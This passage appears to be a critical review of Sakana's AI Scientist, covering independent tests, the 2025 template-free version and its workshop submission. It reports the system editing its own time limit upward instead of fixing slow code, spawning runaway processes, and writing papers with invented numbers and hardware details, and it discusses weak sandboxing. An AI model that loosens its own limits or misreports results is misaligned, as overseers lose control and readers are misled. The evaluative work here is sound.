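The system's freedom to edit and run code also caused problems outside the papers it wrote. In one run, the experiment program launched a new copy of itself each time it ran, and the number of processes grew until someone stepped in. In another, the program saved the network's state after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, shows one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four.

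The developers told Dharna and colleagues that the system had tried "sneaky ways" to run for longer. Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the system in depth, thought the developers gave it too much credit. In a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, he points out that Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so removing the time limit is an unsurprising response to a time-out. The preprint's prompt for this step supports his view, since it doesn't mention a time limit or forbid changing one. Whatever the explanation, a time limit that the program can edit does not reliably contain it.

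Lu and colleagues write that the 2024 version had minimal sandboxing, with few barriers between the code and the rest of the computer. They recommend running it in an isolated container with limited storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. The system also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries, another reason to isolate it.

### The developers' judgement

Lu and colleagues put the system at about the level of an early-stage machine learning researcher, who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works. The dual-scale paper partly fits this description, but it also contains invented hardware details and descriptions of images the system had not seen, which would be serious faults even in a beginner's work. Astral Codex Ten reported that experts who had read the papers found them trivial and poorly reasoned.

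In the preprint, Lu and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content of this version of The AI Scientist "at face value" and suggest treating its papers as hints of ideas worth following up. One of the grokking papers, for example, looked for a link between grokking and how far a network's description can be compressed, but estimated the length of that description only by counting the parameters above a threshold. The Automated Reviewer gave the paper a 3, and Lu and colleagues thought the idea interesting but poorly executed. Months later, according to Dharna and colleagues, human researchers independently published a deeper and better-executed study of effectively the same idea.

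## The first independent test, in Siegen and Singapore

The 2024 preprint describes many ways the system fails but gives few figures for how often. Beel, Kan and Baumgart gave the system a research task of their own, followed twelve ideas from proposal to paper, and counted how many went wrong at each step.

According to WING's *Assessing the AI Scientist*, the collaboration began in October 2024, when Joeran Beel of the University of Siegen spent a sabbatical with WING, Min-Yen Kan's research group at the National University of Singapore. Moritz Baumgart, a third-year computer science student in Siegen, joined remotely and did the installation, coding and experiments. He was a strong Python programmer with basic knowledge of machine learning.

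### The task

Beel and colleagues had assumed that the system could do research from a prompt alone, and found that they had to write a template for it. They chose recommender systems, programs that predict what a person will like, and asked for ways to reduce their energy use. The template trains FunkSVD, a simple recommender, on the MovieLens-100k film ratings. In its basic form, FunkSVD describes each user $u$ and each film $i$ by a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

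$$\hat r_{ui}=\sum_{f=1}^{F}p_{uf}\,q_{if}.$$

Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the numbers slightly after each rating or small batch of ratings to reduce the error. All this runs on an ordinary processor. The language model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the developers had also used.

The team supplied two example ideas. One was to adapt the learning rate during training, which they knew was not new. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a way to save energy when measuring a method's error. Beel had proposed it with two other colleagues in 2024, and Baumgart had led an evaluation of it for recommender systems. The system added ten more ideas. The table shows the net number of characters that Aider, the coding assistant, added to the 6,260-character template for each idea.

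| Idea | Source | Experiment | First edit | Four later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-fold cross-validation | Team | Ran | 818 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning rate | Team | Ran | 95 | 1,202 |
| Factor pruning | System | Failed | – | – |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | System | Ran | 538 | 0 |
| Green metrics | System | Ran | 168 | 417 |
| Quantised SGD | System | Ran | 1,173 | 408 |
| Time-aware early stopping | System | Ran | 392 | 4 |
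| Interaction-priority SGD | System | Failed | – | – |
| Micro-batching | System | Failed | – | – |
| Sparse-aware SGD | System | Ran | 524 | 1 |
| Cluster-aware SGD | System | Failed | – | – |
| Hybrid matrix factorisation | System | Failed | – | – |

### The novelty check

The system labelled all twelve ideas novel. At least four were not, namely the team's two examples plus hybrid matrix factorisation and micro-batching (processing the training data in small groups). Several others applied a known technique, such as pruning, to matrix factorisation, the family of methods that includes FunkSVD. Beel and colleagues allow that some of these may be new within recommender systems. The novelty check had rejected some ideas in earlier trials, so it didn't approve everything automatically.

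They blame the errors on keyword matching, but that cannot fully explain them. Earlier papers use the exact term "e-fold cross-validation", and Semantic Scholar lists them, so a keyword search for that term should have found them. Either the model searched for something else or it disregarded the results. The papers probably weren't in its training data, because they appeared in the same year as the model. The finished e-fold paper doesn't cite the earlier papers either.

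### Five failed experiments

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that Aider could not fix. Aider often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. All five were among the system's own ten ideas, so half of those ideas never produced a result.

In the developers' own runs, GPT-4o completed the experiments for 45 per cent of its ideas, compared with 58 per cent in Siegen. It then failed to write up about a third of these, whereas all seven successful experiments in Siegen led to a paper. The simpler template used in Siegen may have helped. With only twelve ideas tested there, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate in Siegen runs from about 15 to 72 per cent.

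### The e-fold experiment

An experiment that runs can still be worthless, and the clearest example is the one on e-fold cross-validation. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into $k$ parts and train the method $k$ times, leaving out a different part each time. They measure the error $E_j$ on each part left out and report the average,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}E_j.$$

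With ten parts, this takes ten training runs. E-fold cross-validation replaces the fixed $k$ with a number $e$ that the program chooses or adjusts as it runs, to avoid more training than a reliable estimate requires. A fair test would compare the two procedures' estimates and energy use.

The system planned to try $e$ = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept $e$ at 2, so the experiment could not show how $e$ affects the result. The system also failed to rerun the k-fold baseline, and the comparison made e-fold cross-validation look better than k-fold.

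Beel and colleagues call that outcome impossible, because e-fold cross-validation can save energy but by design cannot perform better than the full procedure. The number of folds affects how well researchers can estimate a recommender's error, not how good the recommender is. Two folds could give a lower average error than ten by chance, or because the programs used different training data, but neither would be an advantage of the method. The example idea gave the goal as saving energy while keeping the estimates reliable, so the system had enough information to flag a gain in performance as suspect.

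### How much the code changed

According to the study's abstract, each iteration added 8 per cent more characters on average, but only the first edit added that much, at 529 characters. The next four added 118, 83, 66 and 21, or between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the template. For four of the seven ideas, the code hardly grew after the first edit.

Beel and colleagues take this as a sign that the system adapts little and reworks the template instead of devising new methods. Code length is weak evidence for that, because a good series of experiments often varies a single number, and a long edit can be useless. If Aider had correctly changed $e$ from 2 to 3 between runs, the net change in length would also have been zero. The e-fold code is better evidence, since it shows that the planned variation never happened.

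### The seven papers

The seven papers were six to eight pages long, and six had tables or charts. The median paper cited five works. Only five of the 34 references across the papers were from 2020 or later, and the papers often cited general works such as a standard textbook on deep learning. Every paper had a poor related work section, and these sections often cited irrelevant work.

Four papers had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated passages or unfinished sections, including one with the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or invented numbers in their results and experimental settings. The developers had found that the main results in their dual-scale diffusion paper matched the logs exactly, but that was a single paper, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Siegen papers are also a small sample, but they show that an instruction to use only real results did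 not reliably stop GPT-4o from reporting false ones.

One paper claimed to have made the recommender more energy-efficient. Training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds and prediction error also fell, but memory use rose. The paper didn't discuss whether a one-second difference was meaningful, or why a method designed to save energy should also improve predictions. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, so readers couldn't tell whether such a gain was due to chance.

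### The built-in reviewer

The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. One common complaint was that they used only one small dataset, which was true but resulted from the template. It also raised reasonable concerns about weak theoretical justification. However, Beel and colleagues report that it identified none of the serious errors they had found, such as missing sections, repeated text and flawed results.

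Beel and colleagues also gave the program ten human-written papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes submissions and reviews. Human reviewers had accepted five and rejected five. The program rejected nine, and the researchers conclude that it is strongly biased towards rejection.

The evaluators' account of the ten papers is contradictory. They write that the program's nine rejections included four papers that people had accepted, and that the one paper it accepted was one that people had rejected. If the second statement is right, the program must have rejected all five papers that people had accepted, not four, and agreed with the human decision on four of the ten. If the first is right, it accepted one of those five and agreed on six. Guessing would give five on average, so the test doesn't show whether the program is better or worse than chance. The developers' validation on hundreds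 of papers is much stronger evidence about its accuracy.

### Cost and human work

OpenAI's fees came to 42 dollars for the whole test, or 6 dollars per paper. The developers had paid about 20 dollars for each GPT-4o paper. Part of the difference is due to the simpler experiments, which cost 3.50 dollars per idea instead of 5.84. The rest is because Baumgart got a paper from 58 per cent of the ideas, compared with 29 per cent for the developers. The study's abstract gives a range of 6 to 15 dollars, but the upper figure comes from Sakana AI, and Beel and colleagues considered it realistic for more demanding work.

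The installation took about 5 hours and the template another 15. The team spent about 10 more hours thinking up the example ideas, checking the output and refining results. Excluding installation, that is about 25 hours, or roughly 3.5 per paper. The team did not time anyone writing a paper of this quality, but estimates that a student would need 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, which would make the system 3 to 11 times faster.

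The advantage also depends on making several papers from one template, since all 15 hours spent on the template would otherwise count toward a single paper. The 3.5 hours do not include the work of making the results trustworthy, and four of the seven papers still contained false numbers after the team had finished.

### A mixed verdict

Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They write that such tools currently have little practical value, and that venues should not yet publish papers generated entirely by AI. But they also call the system a milestone because it produces complete papers quickly and cheaply. They regard its faults as technical problems that later systems will probably overcome.

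They add that many reviewers or university teachers who only skim might not be able to tell its papers from human work. They didn't test this on any readers, and an empty conclusion or a missing figure would reveal that some of the papers were machine-written. Their proposal for research logs is better supported. A published record of the prompts, code changes and abandoned runs would let others find errors that a paper's text may not show, like the fixed value of $e$.

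*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) later appeared in the June 2025 issue of *SIGIR Forum*, a publication for information retrieval researchers. The subtitle "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?" replaced the preprint's question of whether autonomous research was "Wishful Thinking or an Emerging Reality". The abstract kept the preprint's figures and conclusions, including the misleading claim that every iteration added 8 per cent.

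### How far the results apply

The team acknowledge that they used one dataset, one research area, one template and fixed example ideas. They also used only one language model, GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's papers scored higher on all three templates in the developers' runs. The Siegen figures therefore describe the 2024 version with GPT-4o on a small task, and the same system with Sonnet might have done better.

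Baumgart's inexperience probably matters less. A specialist might have written a template with more datasets, which would have answered the reviewer's complaint about the single dataset. But a better template would not have prevented the unfilled "Conclusions Here" or the wrong numbers in the text, because those errors arose in steps the system carried out itself.

The three researchers designed the test and judged the results themselves, without outside readers. They could easily recognise a wrong result on e-fold cross-validation, because Beel had helped to invent the method and Baumgart had evaluated it. But the papers on it were only months old, which made it an unusually hard test of the literature search. The failure with micro-batching is stronger evidence that the search was weak, because Beel and colleagues cite work on that technique from 2018.

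### A student's replication

Papoyan (2025), in *AI Scientist in Practice*, repeated much of the test for a practical course in machine learning at Siegen, using the same version of GPT-4o, film ratings and goal of saving energy. Three of his eight runs failed. Together with the original twelve runs, that makes 8 failures in 20, which narrows the confidence interval for the failure rate to about 19 to 64 per cent.

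Papoyan judged all five ideas he examined to be already known, although the system had classified four of them as novel. He relied on his general knowledge rather than a systematic literature search. The median paper had four references, and none of the papers cited anything published after 2019. One paper, on the effect of batch size in a film recommender, discussed the transformer, which was unrelated to its subject. Several papers had image file names in place of figures. None repeated an experiment with different random seeds.

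Each paper cost about 9 euros in fees. Papoyan estimated that electricity added another 10 cents per run, so for experiments this small it hardly matters that the original study left it out. The replication came from Beel's own university and used almost the same task. It shows that the first results were not a fluke of one batch of runs, but not whether they hold for other subjects.

### Borrowed ideas

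Another outside check used papers that The AI Scientist had already produced. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel and feasible such ideas were, which doesn't require searching for a particular earlier paper.

Ten of the documents were papers by The AI Scientist. The experts gave two of them a 5, for a method that closely matches earlier work, and one a 4, for substantial borrowing. The earlier researchers confirmed the overlaps. One case Gupta and Pruthi describe is DualDiff, a diffusion paper that splits the denoiser into two networks. The dual-scale paper, whose idea the developers had thought little explored, takes a similar approach.

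The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which makes them search harder but can also lead them to mistake a loose resemblance for copying. Confirmation by the original authors is a useful safeguard, but those authors have an interest in receiving credit. Ten papers are also too few to estimate how often the system borrows, though three cases in ten are hard to reconcile with a working novelty check. Gupta and Pruthi found in controlled experiments that plagiarism detection software is inadequate for catching borrowed ideas, so using it would not solve the problem.

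The system's developers disputed the plagiarism findings. Beel reports in a post for his Siegen research group, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), that they argued many of the missing citations were omissions common among human authors. That is a reasonable answer to an accusation of plagiarism, but it doesn't defend the novelty check, which was meant to find such work before the experiments began. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list reusing other people's ideas without proper credit among the risks of automated research. They also concede problems with naive ideas, faulty implementations, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations, but the paper's 64 references include neither the Siegen study nor the plagiarism study.

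## The 2025 version: research without a template

The team in Siegen spent about 15 hours writing a template before the 2024 version could start on their topic. Yamada and colleagues regarded this dependence on human code as the system's main limitation, since every new topic needed another template. They also found its experiments short-sighted, because each change to the code built on the previous one. The system could not return to an earlier version and try something else, so a poor second experiment could spoil the remaining three.

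The 2025 version addresses both problems and starts from a broad topic, such as the description of a workshop.

### Ideas written like abstracts

The 2024 version prompted the language model for changes to existing code. The 2025 version prompts it for something closer to a grant proposal, which should start from a simple question or hypothesis and be affordable for a university laboratory. The model writes a title, a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and a list of risks. It no longer rates its idea for interest, feasibility and novelty.

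In 2024 the novelty check came after the idea was complete and could only pass or reject it. Now the model searches Semantic Scholar while it is still working on the proposal, so what it finds can change the idea. At each step it chooses either to search the literature or to finalise the idea. In *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a walk-through of the released code, codepointer writes that no idea can be finished without at least one search. But the line quoted there only tells the model that it "should" search, and a model can ignore that instruction. The new arrangement also doesn't help if the model searches with the wrong terms.

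Without a template, the system may complete far less work than a proposal describes. The proposal behind the successful workshop paper was to add a penalty during training to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. It listed six pieces of work, including tests on machine translation and a comparison with rival methods, but the finished paper tested the penalty only on artificial arithmetic problems.

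### Is it really template-free?

Yamada and colleagues write that the new version no longer relies on code templates written by people. The blogger lovkush called this literally false in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* The instructions for generating ideas require that a proposal can start "from the provided codebase", and the program file that lovkush examined inserted such code into the prompt. However, this was generic code for loading data and training a network, whereas a 2024 template contained a particular experiment. lovkush had only skimmed the material and acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding.

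The instruction is probably a leftover from the earlier version. It appears in the prompts that Yamada and colleagues published, but those prompts give the model no code, only the workshop's description and its own earlier proposals. Under the prompt for the first experiment, the model must write a program that covers everything from data preparation to evaluation. The file lovkush read also had "nanoGPT", the name of a 2024 template, as its default setting.

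"Template-free" means that nobody has to write code for each topic. People still supply a good deal of general guidance. The prompts contain rules for using the graphics processor, scaling a network's inputs and saving results, and the developers fixed the order of the research steps.

### The four stages

A program called the experiment progress manager takes each idea through four stages. Each stage consists of experiments, or nodes, which may run for at most an hour each.

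| Stage | Work | The stage ends when | Nodes, workshop papers | Nodes, later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Write a simple working version | A basic prototype has run successfully | 21 | 16 or 20 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training has stabilised and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 | 16 or 20 |
| Main research | Carry out the research plan | The computing budget is used up | 12 | 16 |
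| Ablations | Remove or vary components | The computing budget is used up | 12 | 16 |

A workshop paper could therefore draw on up to 57 nodes, compared with five experiments in the 2024 version, but many of those nodes would be attempts to repair code.

The developers have also described a different rule for leaving the tuning stage: the code must outperform the baseline on measures that the language model chose just after generating the idea. Code can run stably on two datasets without outperforming the baseline, so it matters which rule the program follows. In the released code, according to codepointer, a language model judges whether a stage is complete and lists any unmet criteria, so the decision to move on can be wrong, like any other language model output.

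Tuning the baseline before the main research addresses a common source of false improvements. Against an untuned baseline, almost any change that comes with better settings will look like progress. In the main stage, the manager also checks whether experiments finish much faster than the time allowed and, if so, suggests making them more complex.

The last stage reserves part of the budget for ablations, so the 2025 version could have run the one missing from the dual-scale diffusion paper. But the language model selects which ablations to run and might not have selected that one.

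### How the tree search works

The search method comes from AIDE, a program for machine learning engineering that writes many versions of a solution and develops the ones with the best scores. Engineering tasks often have a single measure of success, such as validation accuracy. But research experiments may have different aims, so no single number can rank them. Yamada and colleagues therefore had a language model compare the nodes.

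The system keeps a record of each node. It contains the plan, the code, any error message, the running time, the measurements, a language model's comments on the code, the plotting script, the figures and a vision model's comments on them. It also contains the node's status, buggy or non-buggy. The search proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan and a complete Python program, and the system runs the program.
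2. If the program crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node as buggy.
3. If the program finishes, the system plots the results and passes the figures to a vision model. A problem such as a missing legend or a misleading plot also makes the node buggy. Otherwise it is non-buggy.
4. The system picks several nodes to develop. With a fixed probability it takes a buggy node, and otherwise a language model picks the most promising non-buggy one, judging by the measurements, the course of training and the plots.
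5. For each node picked, a language model writes a new version, called a child, that repairs or improves it. The system runs all the children in parallel.
6. The system repeats these steps until the stage ends. A language model then compares the nodes at the ends of the branches and picks one as the starting point, or root, of the next stage.

By default, up to four nodes run at once. For the workshop papers, the developers set the probability of choosing a buggy node to 1, so repairs always came first, up to three in a row on the same branch. In later experiments they lowered the probability to 0.2 and allowed four repairs in a row. On average, at most 0.8 of every four nodes then went to repairs, and the rest went to improving working code.

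The 2025 version can abandon a faulty branch and continue from another, which helps with the cycles of faulty code that Beel and colleagues saw.

A node's status is weak evidence of whether the experiment is right. The upscaling mistake in the dual-scale diffusion paper did not cause a crash, so the 2025 version would not have marked the code as buggy because of it. The language model that comments on the code is more likely to catch such a mistake, because it receives the hypothesis along with the code and the results and has to identify the biggest problem. Its comments feed into the next version of the experiment but do not change the node's status, so an experiment with a serious logical mistake can still go on to the next stage.

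The model that picks the best node also receives a warning not to rely too heavily on validation loss, because nodes may have different training objectives. The warning may prevent some of the invalid comparisons that the 2024 version made, but the program doesn't check whether two numbers measure the same thing.

### Repeated runs

Choosing the best of many experiments favours the lucky ones. Suppose that 12 nodes all have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and that their measured results vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The best of the 12 will score 91.6 per cent on average, even though none of the code changes helped.

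Replication nodes reduce this problem by running the chosen experiment again with different random seeds. In the example, the new runs would average about 90 per cent. An aggregation node then collects the results of the replications and draws figures with their mean and standard deviation, without running any new experiments. Such figures would have helped readers of the dual-scale paper judge whether its gain was due to chance.

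The default is three replications, according to codepointer. That is enough to expose a very lucky run, but with three results the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side. The program sets the new seed at the top of the script, so a script that later sets a fixed seed could override it. The three runs would then agree closely without testing whether the result depends on the seed.

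Replication also repeats any mistake in the code, such as the leaks of future tokens in some of the 2024 experiments.

Hyperparameter nodes and ablation nodes each try one variation, and the system keeps a list of tested variations to avoid repeating them. Such a list would not necessarily have prevented the failure of the e-fold experiment in Siegen, because it would have looked complete even though the code ignored the planned variations.

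### An example: shortcuts in image recognition

Lu and colleagues illustrate the search with a project on shortcuts. If most photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, a network may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird, and then fail on a waterbird photographed on land. Networks often learn such clues early in training, so the system proposed suppressing features that a network learns unusually fast.

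The code at the root node created a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with colours biased to give a clue to the digit. It tested whether slowing learning in certain weights would make the network rely less on colour. Early in the search, the system tuned the strength of this slowing in one node. In another, it fixed a training crash, strengthened the colour clue and added CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. CelebA also met the requirement for a second dataset before the system could leave the tuning stage.

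Another node balanced the combinations of colour and digit in the training and test data because some combinations had no examples. This was a sensible fix, but it could have ruined the experiment, because if every digit appears equally often in every colour, colour gives no clue to the digit and there is no shortcut to avoid. The published description doesn't give the proportions, so it is unclear how far the balancing went.

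The search then added Waterbirds, a dataset built to test whether models rely on image backgrounds. It replaced uneven data splits with stratified sampling, which keeps group proportions the same in each split, and switched to a ResNet, a standard image recognition network, already trained on other images. Another node fixed an error by keeping image data out of a table. The ablations varied, among other things, the length of the warm-up period, how the penalty adapts during training and its strength.

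Apart from the ablations, only the tuning clearly concerned the method itself. The other later steps repaired code, added data or improved the test. The search did a lot of work that the 2024 version left to the template's author, but the root node already contained the scientific idea.

### A model that looks at the figures

The 2025 version adds a vision model, GPT-4o, to check figures at two points. During the experiments, GPT-4o looks for problems such as unclear labels, missing legends and axes that make no sense. After the first draft, the system shows GPT-4o screenshots of the figures from the PDF, with their captions and the passages that mention them. GPT-4o checks that all three agree and looks for figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix.

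These checks can catch unreadable plots and some unfounded descriptions, both of which appeared in the 2024 papers. They can also waste effort, because the system marks a node as buggy for an unclear label just as it does for a crash. With the settings used for the workshop papers, it would repair the label before trying to improve any working experiment.

A vision model can also misread a plot. The developers published the system's summaries of a run from August 2025, on a penalty meant to stop networks from relying on misleading colours. The main measure was accuracy on the group of images the network handled worst. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the unmodified method scored 80.9 per cent by this measure and a "multi-scale" variant scored 71.1 per cent. According to the summary of the vision model's feedback, however, the multi-scale variant improved robustness. The same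 kind of mistake had appeared in the dual-scale paper.

A more basic problem with the same experiment was that it could not show whether the penalty helped, because every method, including the unmodified one, classified every image of handwritten digits and clothing correctly. In one of the ablations that followed, accuracy was only 85 per cent on the clothing and fell from about 90 to 44 per cent on CIFAR-10. The colours in the original experiment had probably indicated the correct labels. The system still picked this experiment as the best of the main research stage.

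Yamada and colleagues found that the final check had missed a caption with a wrong interpretation of its figure in the accepted workshop paper.

### Data from Hugging Face

The 2025 version can download datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, a public collection of data and models, usually with a single line of code. Its prompt lists ten example datasets, including satellite images, film reviews and school mathematics problems. If a dataset is not on the Hub, a person has to download it and add instructions for using it. Yamada and colleagues call the approach somewhat ad hoc because not every dataset supports the one-line command.

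Many datasets on the Hub are already divided into training, validation and test data, which makes accidental overlap less likely. This protection is absent when the system generates its own data, as it did for the accepted workshop paper. The developers later found that the paper's training and test sets overlapped.

Wider access to data also makes the system harder to contain. For the 2024 version, the developers recommended blocking all internet access except to Semantic Scholar, but the 2025 version needs the internet to fetch datasets. They say each experiment can read and write files only in a separate folder for its run. However, the program starts each experiment as a separate process, which normally has the same permissions as the program itself, so this alone does not restrict file access. The one-hour limit on each node should at least stop an experiment that runs too long, provided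 the generated code cannot change the limit.

### Writing the paper in one pass

In 2024, Aider filled in the paper section by section. In the 2025 version, a reasoning model writes the whole LaTeX file at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It receives the idea, summaries of the experiments and descriptions of the figures, then revises its draft using the vision model's comments, the output of a LaTeX checker and the current page count. These revisions should catch many of the unfinished sections, broken references and overlong papers that were problems in 2024.

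The developers wrote instructions for the workshop papers that set a four-page limit and told the model that negative or inconclusive results were valid contributions. These instructions should make the model less likely to present a failure as a success, as the 2024 papers sometimes did. But they were written for a workshop on ideas that did not work, so the workshop papers are little evidence of how the system would describe its results elsewhere.

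Before the writing begins, another language model writes a program that draws the final figures from the saved data. codepointer argues that this model cannot alter the measurements because it receives only the names of the data files. This protects the plotted curves, but the prompt also allows the model to copy individual numbers from the summaries. The writing model works from summaries too, so it can still misstate a result in the text. A node's record also omits the processor type, so a sentence about the hardware could be as much of a guess as it was in 2024.

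The system again finds references by searching Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds. It now removes repeated titles, which would deal with duplicates like the one in the dual-scale paper's bibliography, but a citation can still misdescribe its source.

### Which models wrote the workshop papers

The *Nature* paper describes the template-free system with newer language models than those that wrote the workshop papers. The table also lists the released code's default settings, as reported by codepointer. A dash means the description names no model for that task.

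| Task | Workshop papers (April 2025 preprint) | Released code | *Nature* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | – | – | o3 |
| Writing experiment code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Commenting on code and results | GPT-4o | – | o3 |
| Checking figures | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Drawing the final figures | – | o3-mini | – |
| Writing the paper | A reasoning model such as o1 | o1-preview | A reasoning model such as o1 |
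| Reviewing the paper | – | GPT-4o | o4-mini |

The system produced the workshop papers before the newer models were released. lovkush wrote in the week of the April preprint that Sakana AI had announced the acceptance a month earlier. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May. GPT-4o and o1 had come out in 2024, as had the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October. The acceptance is therefore evidence of what the system could do with 2024 models. A reader who saw only the methods description in *Nature* could easily credit it to o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

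### Running time and success rate

Lu and colleagues report in *Nature* that each paper takes from several hours to more than 15, depending on the problem. In the preprint, 15 hours is a maximum set by the developers. The stages account for most of this time. If all 57 nodes of a workshop paper ran for their full hour, four at a time, they would take more than 14 hours, not counting replications or writing. The 2024 version worked through about fifty ideas in around 12 hours on eight processors.

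The 2025 version searches longer, but a note in the code repository says it "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1", especially if a strong template is available. According to the note, the 2024 version has high success rates because it follows a well-defined template, while the 2025 version explores more broadly and succeeds less often. lovkush, who quotes the note in full, points out that neither the announcement nor the preprint included this warning.

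The note gives no figures and doesn't define success. If success means finishing a paper, the 2024 version succeeded with 29 to 58 per cent of its ideas, depending on the language model, and the 2025 version would do worse. That would be unsurprising, since the 2025 version has to write code that people wrote and tested for the 2024 version. In later experiments by the developers, papers scored higher when the search had more nodes, but those scores came from the Automated Reviewer and covered only finished papers. For the workshop, Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass peer review, and they left how often it could do so to later work.

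## The workshop submission of 2025

In early 2025, the developers submitted three papers by the 2025 version of The AI Scientist to the ICLR workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB). The workshop received 43 submissions in total. One paper, about helping neural networks combine things they already know, received an average review score of 6.33 out of 10, which was high enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low.

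### Consent and withdrawal

ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment beforehand. The ethics board of the University of British Columbia also approved it, since the reviewers were in effect research subjects. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the company and the organisers settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that Sakana AI had the reviewers' consent. In practice, this meant that reviewers could opt out of reading machine-written papers.

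The developers also agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers after the review, whatever the scores. They did not want to set a precedent for publishing machine-written research before scientists had settled on rules for it. The papers never appeared on the public pages of OpenReview, but the developers published them on GitHub with their own comments.

Because the successful paper was withdrawn, the organisers never formally decided whether to accept it. They would normally have weighed the reviews, and Sakana AI acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected it. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers would "in all likelihood" have accepted it. "Accepted" is therefore shorthand for a paper that scored above the workshop's threshold.

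Yamada and colleagues want every AI-generated paper to carry a clear label wherever the public can see it. They leave open whether reviewers should be told that a paper is AI-generated before judging it, because knowing could bias them. Sakana AI watermarks all its generated papers and recommends that others do the same.

### When the reviewers knew

The preprint gives two incompatible accounts of when the reviewers learned about the experiment. Yamada and colleagues write in one passage that reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be machine-written and could decline to review them, and in another that reviewers learned of the experiment "only after peer review".

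In the *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), ICBINB's organisers told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and asked anyone who objected to write to them by 11 February. Reviews were due on 28 February, so the reviewers had this information at least 17 days before the deadline. The other statement is wrong if it refers to the experiment as a whole, but it could still be true of the details, because the notice doesn't name Sakana AI or identify the papers.

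The notice may have raised or lowered scores. Some reviewers might have looked for signs of machine writing and marked down papers that seemed suspicious. Others might have excused odd passages because only 7 per cent of the submissions were machine-generated. The developers do not report asking reviewers to guess which papers were machine-generated.

### Where people chose

The system first generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, which the developers had taken from the workshop website. All were about core machine learning. The developers wanted something more applied, so they changed the prompt to ask for uses of deep learning in fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and the system generated about twenty more ideas.

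From these forty or so, the developers picked three that suited the workshop, looked interesting and differed from one another. Two of them, including the idea behind the successful paper, came from the original batch, so the changed prompt did not contribute to that success. The system then ran each idea several times with different random seeds, and each run that finished produced a complete manuscript. The developers read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

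In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list three criteria for choosing which papers to submit. The idea had to suit the workshop, the code had to implement it correctly and run without errors, and the manuscript had to be formatted correctly. Neither rejected paper met all three. Both had question marks in place of some citations, and the code for one lacked a training method that its text described. Either the other candidates were worse or the developers did not apply the criteria strictly.

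When Sakana AI announced the result in March 2025, it mentioned only that people had supplied a broad topic and picked three papers. The April preprint disclosed the changed prompt, the choice of ideas and the repeated runs.

The developers also prepared the data for one paper. The system struggled to get real-world data from the web, so they manually downloaded a collection of photographs of crop pests and diseases and cut it to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments. Yamada and colleagues disclose this in an appendix, but they write in the main text that everything after the choice of topic happened "without any human intervention", which is not accurate for the pest paper. The successful paper needed no such help, because the system generated its own data.

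### Selection or editing

Yamada and colleagues argue that choosing among finished outputs is different from taking part in the research. They compare themselves to a professor who reviews many students' work and decides what is ready to submit. Nobody changed the code, results, figures or text of the chosen manuscripts. Lu and colleagues add that without the filtering, the system would have produced the same papers and many others, at a greater total cost.

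This is a good defence of the claim that the system can write a paper that passes review. Picking a manuscript doesn't improve it, so the system must have been able to produce everything in it. But picking the best of many manuscripts doesn't show that the system's average manuscript is good.

Suppose that one manuscript in ten is good enough for the workshop, and that the developers always recognise a good one. If they choose from $k$ manuscripts, the chance that they have at least one good one is

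$$1-0.9^k,$$

which is 41 per cent for five manuscripts and 65 per cent for ten. The preprint doesn't give the number of runs, so nobody can work backwards from the workshop result to the quality of a typical manuscript.

In their own reviews, the developers gave both rejected papers 3 out of 10 by workshop standards, although each was the best of several attempts at its idea. The manuscripts they left out were presumably no better.

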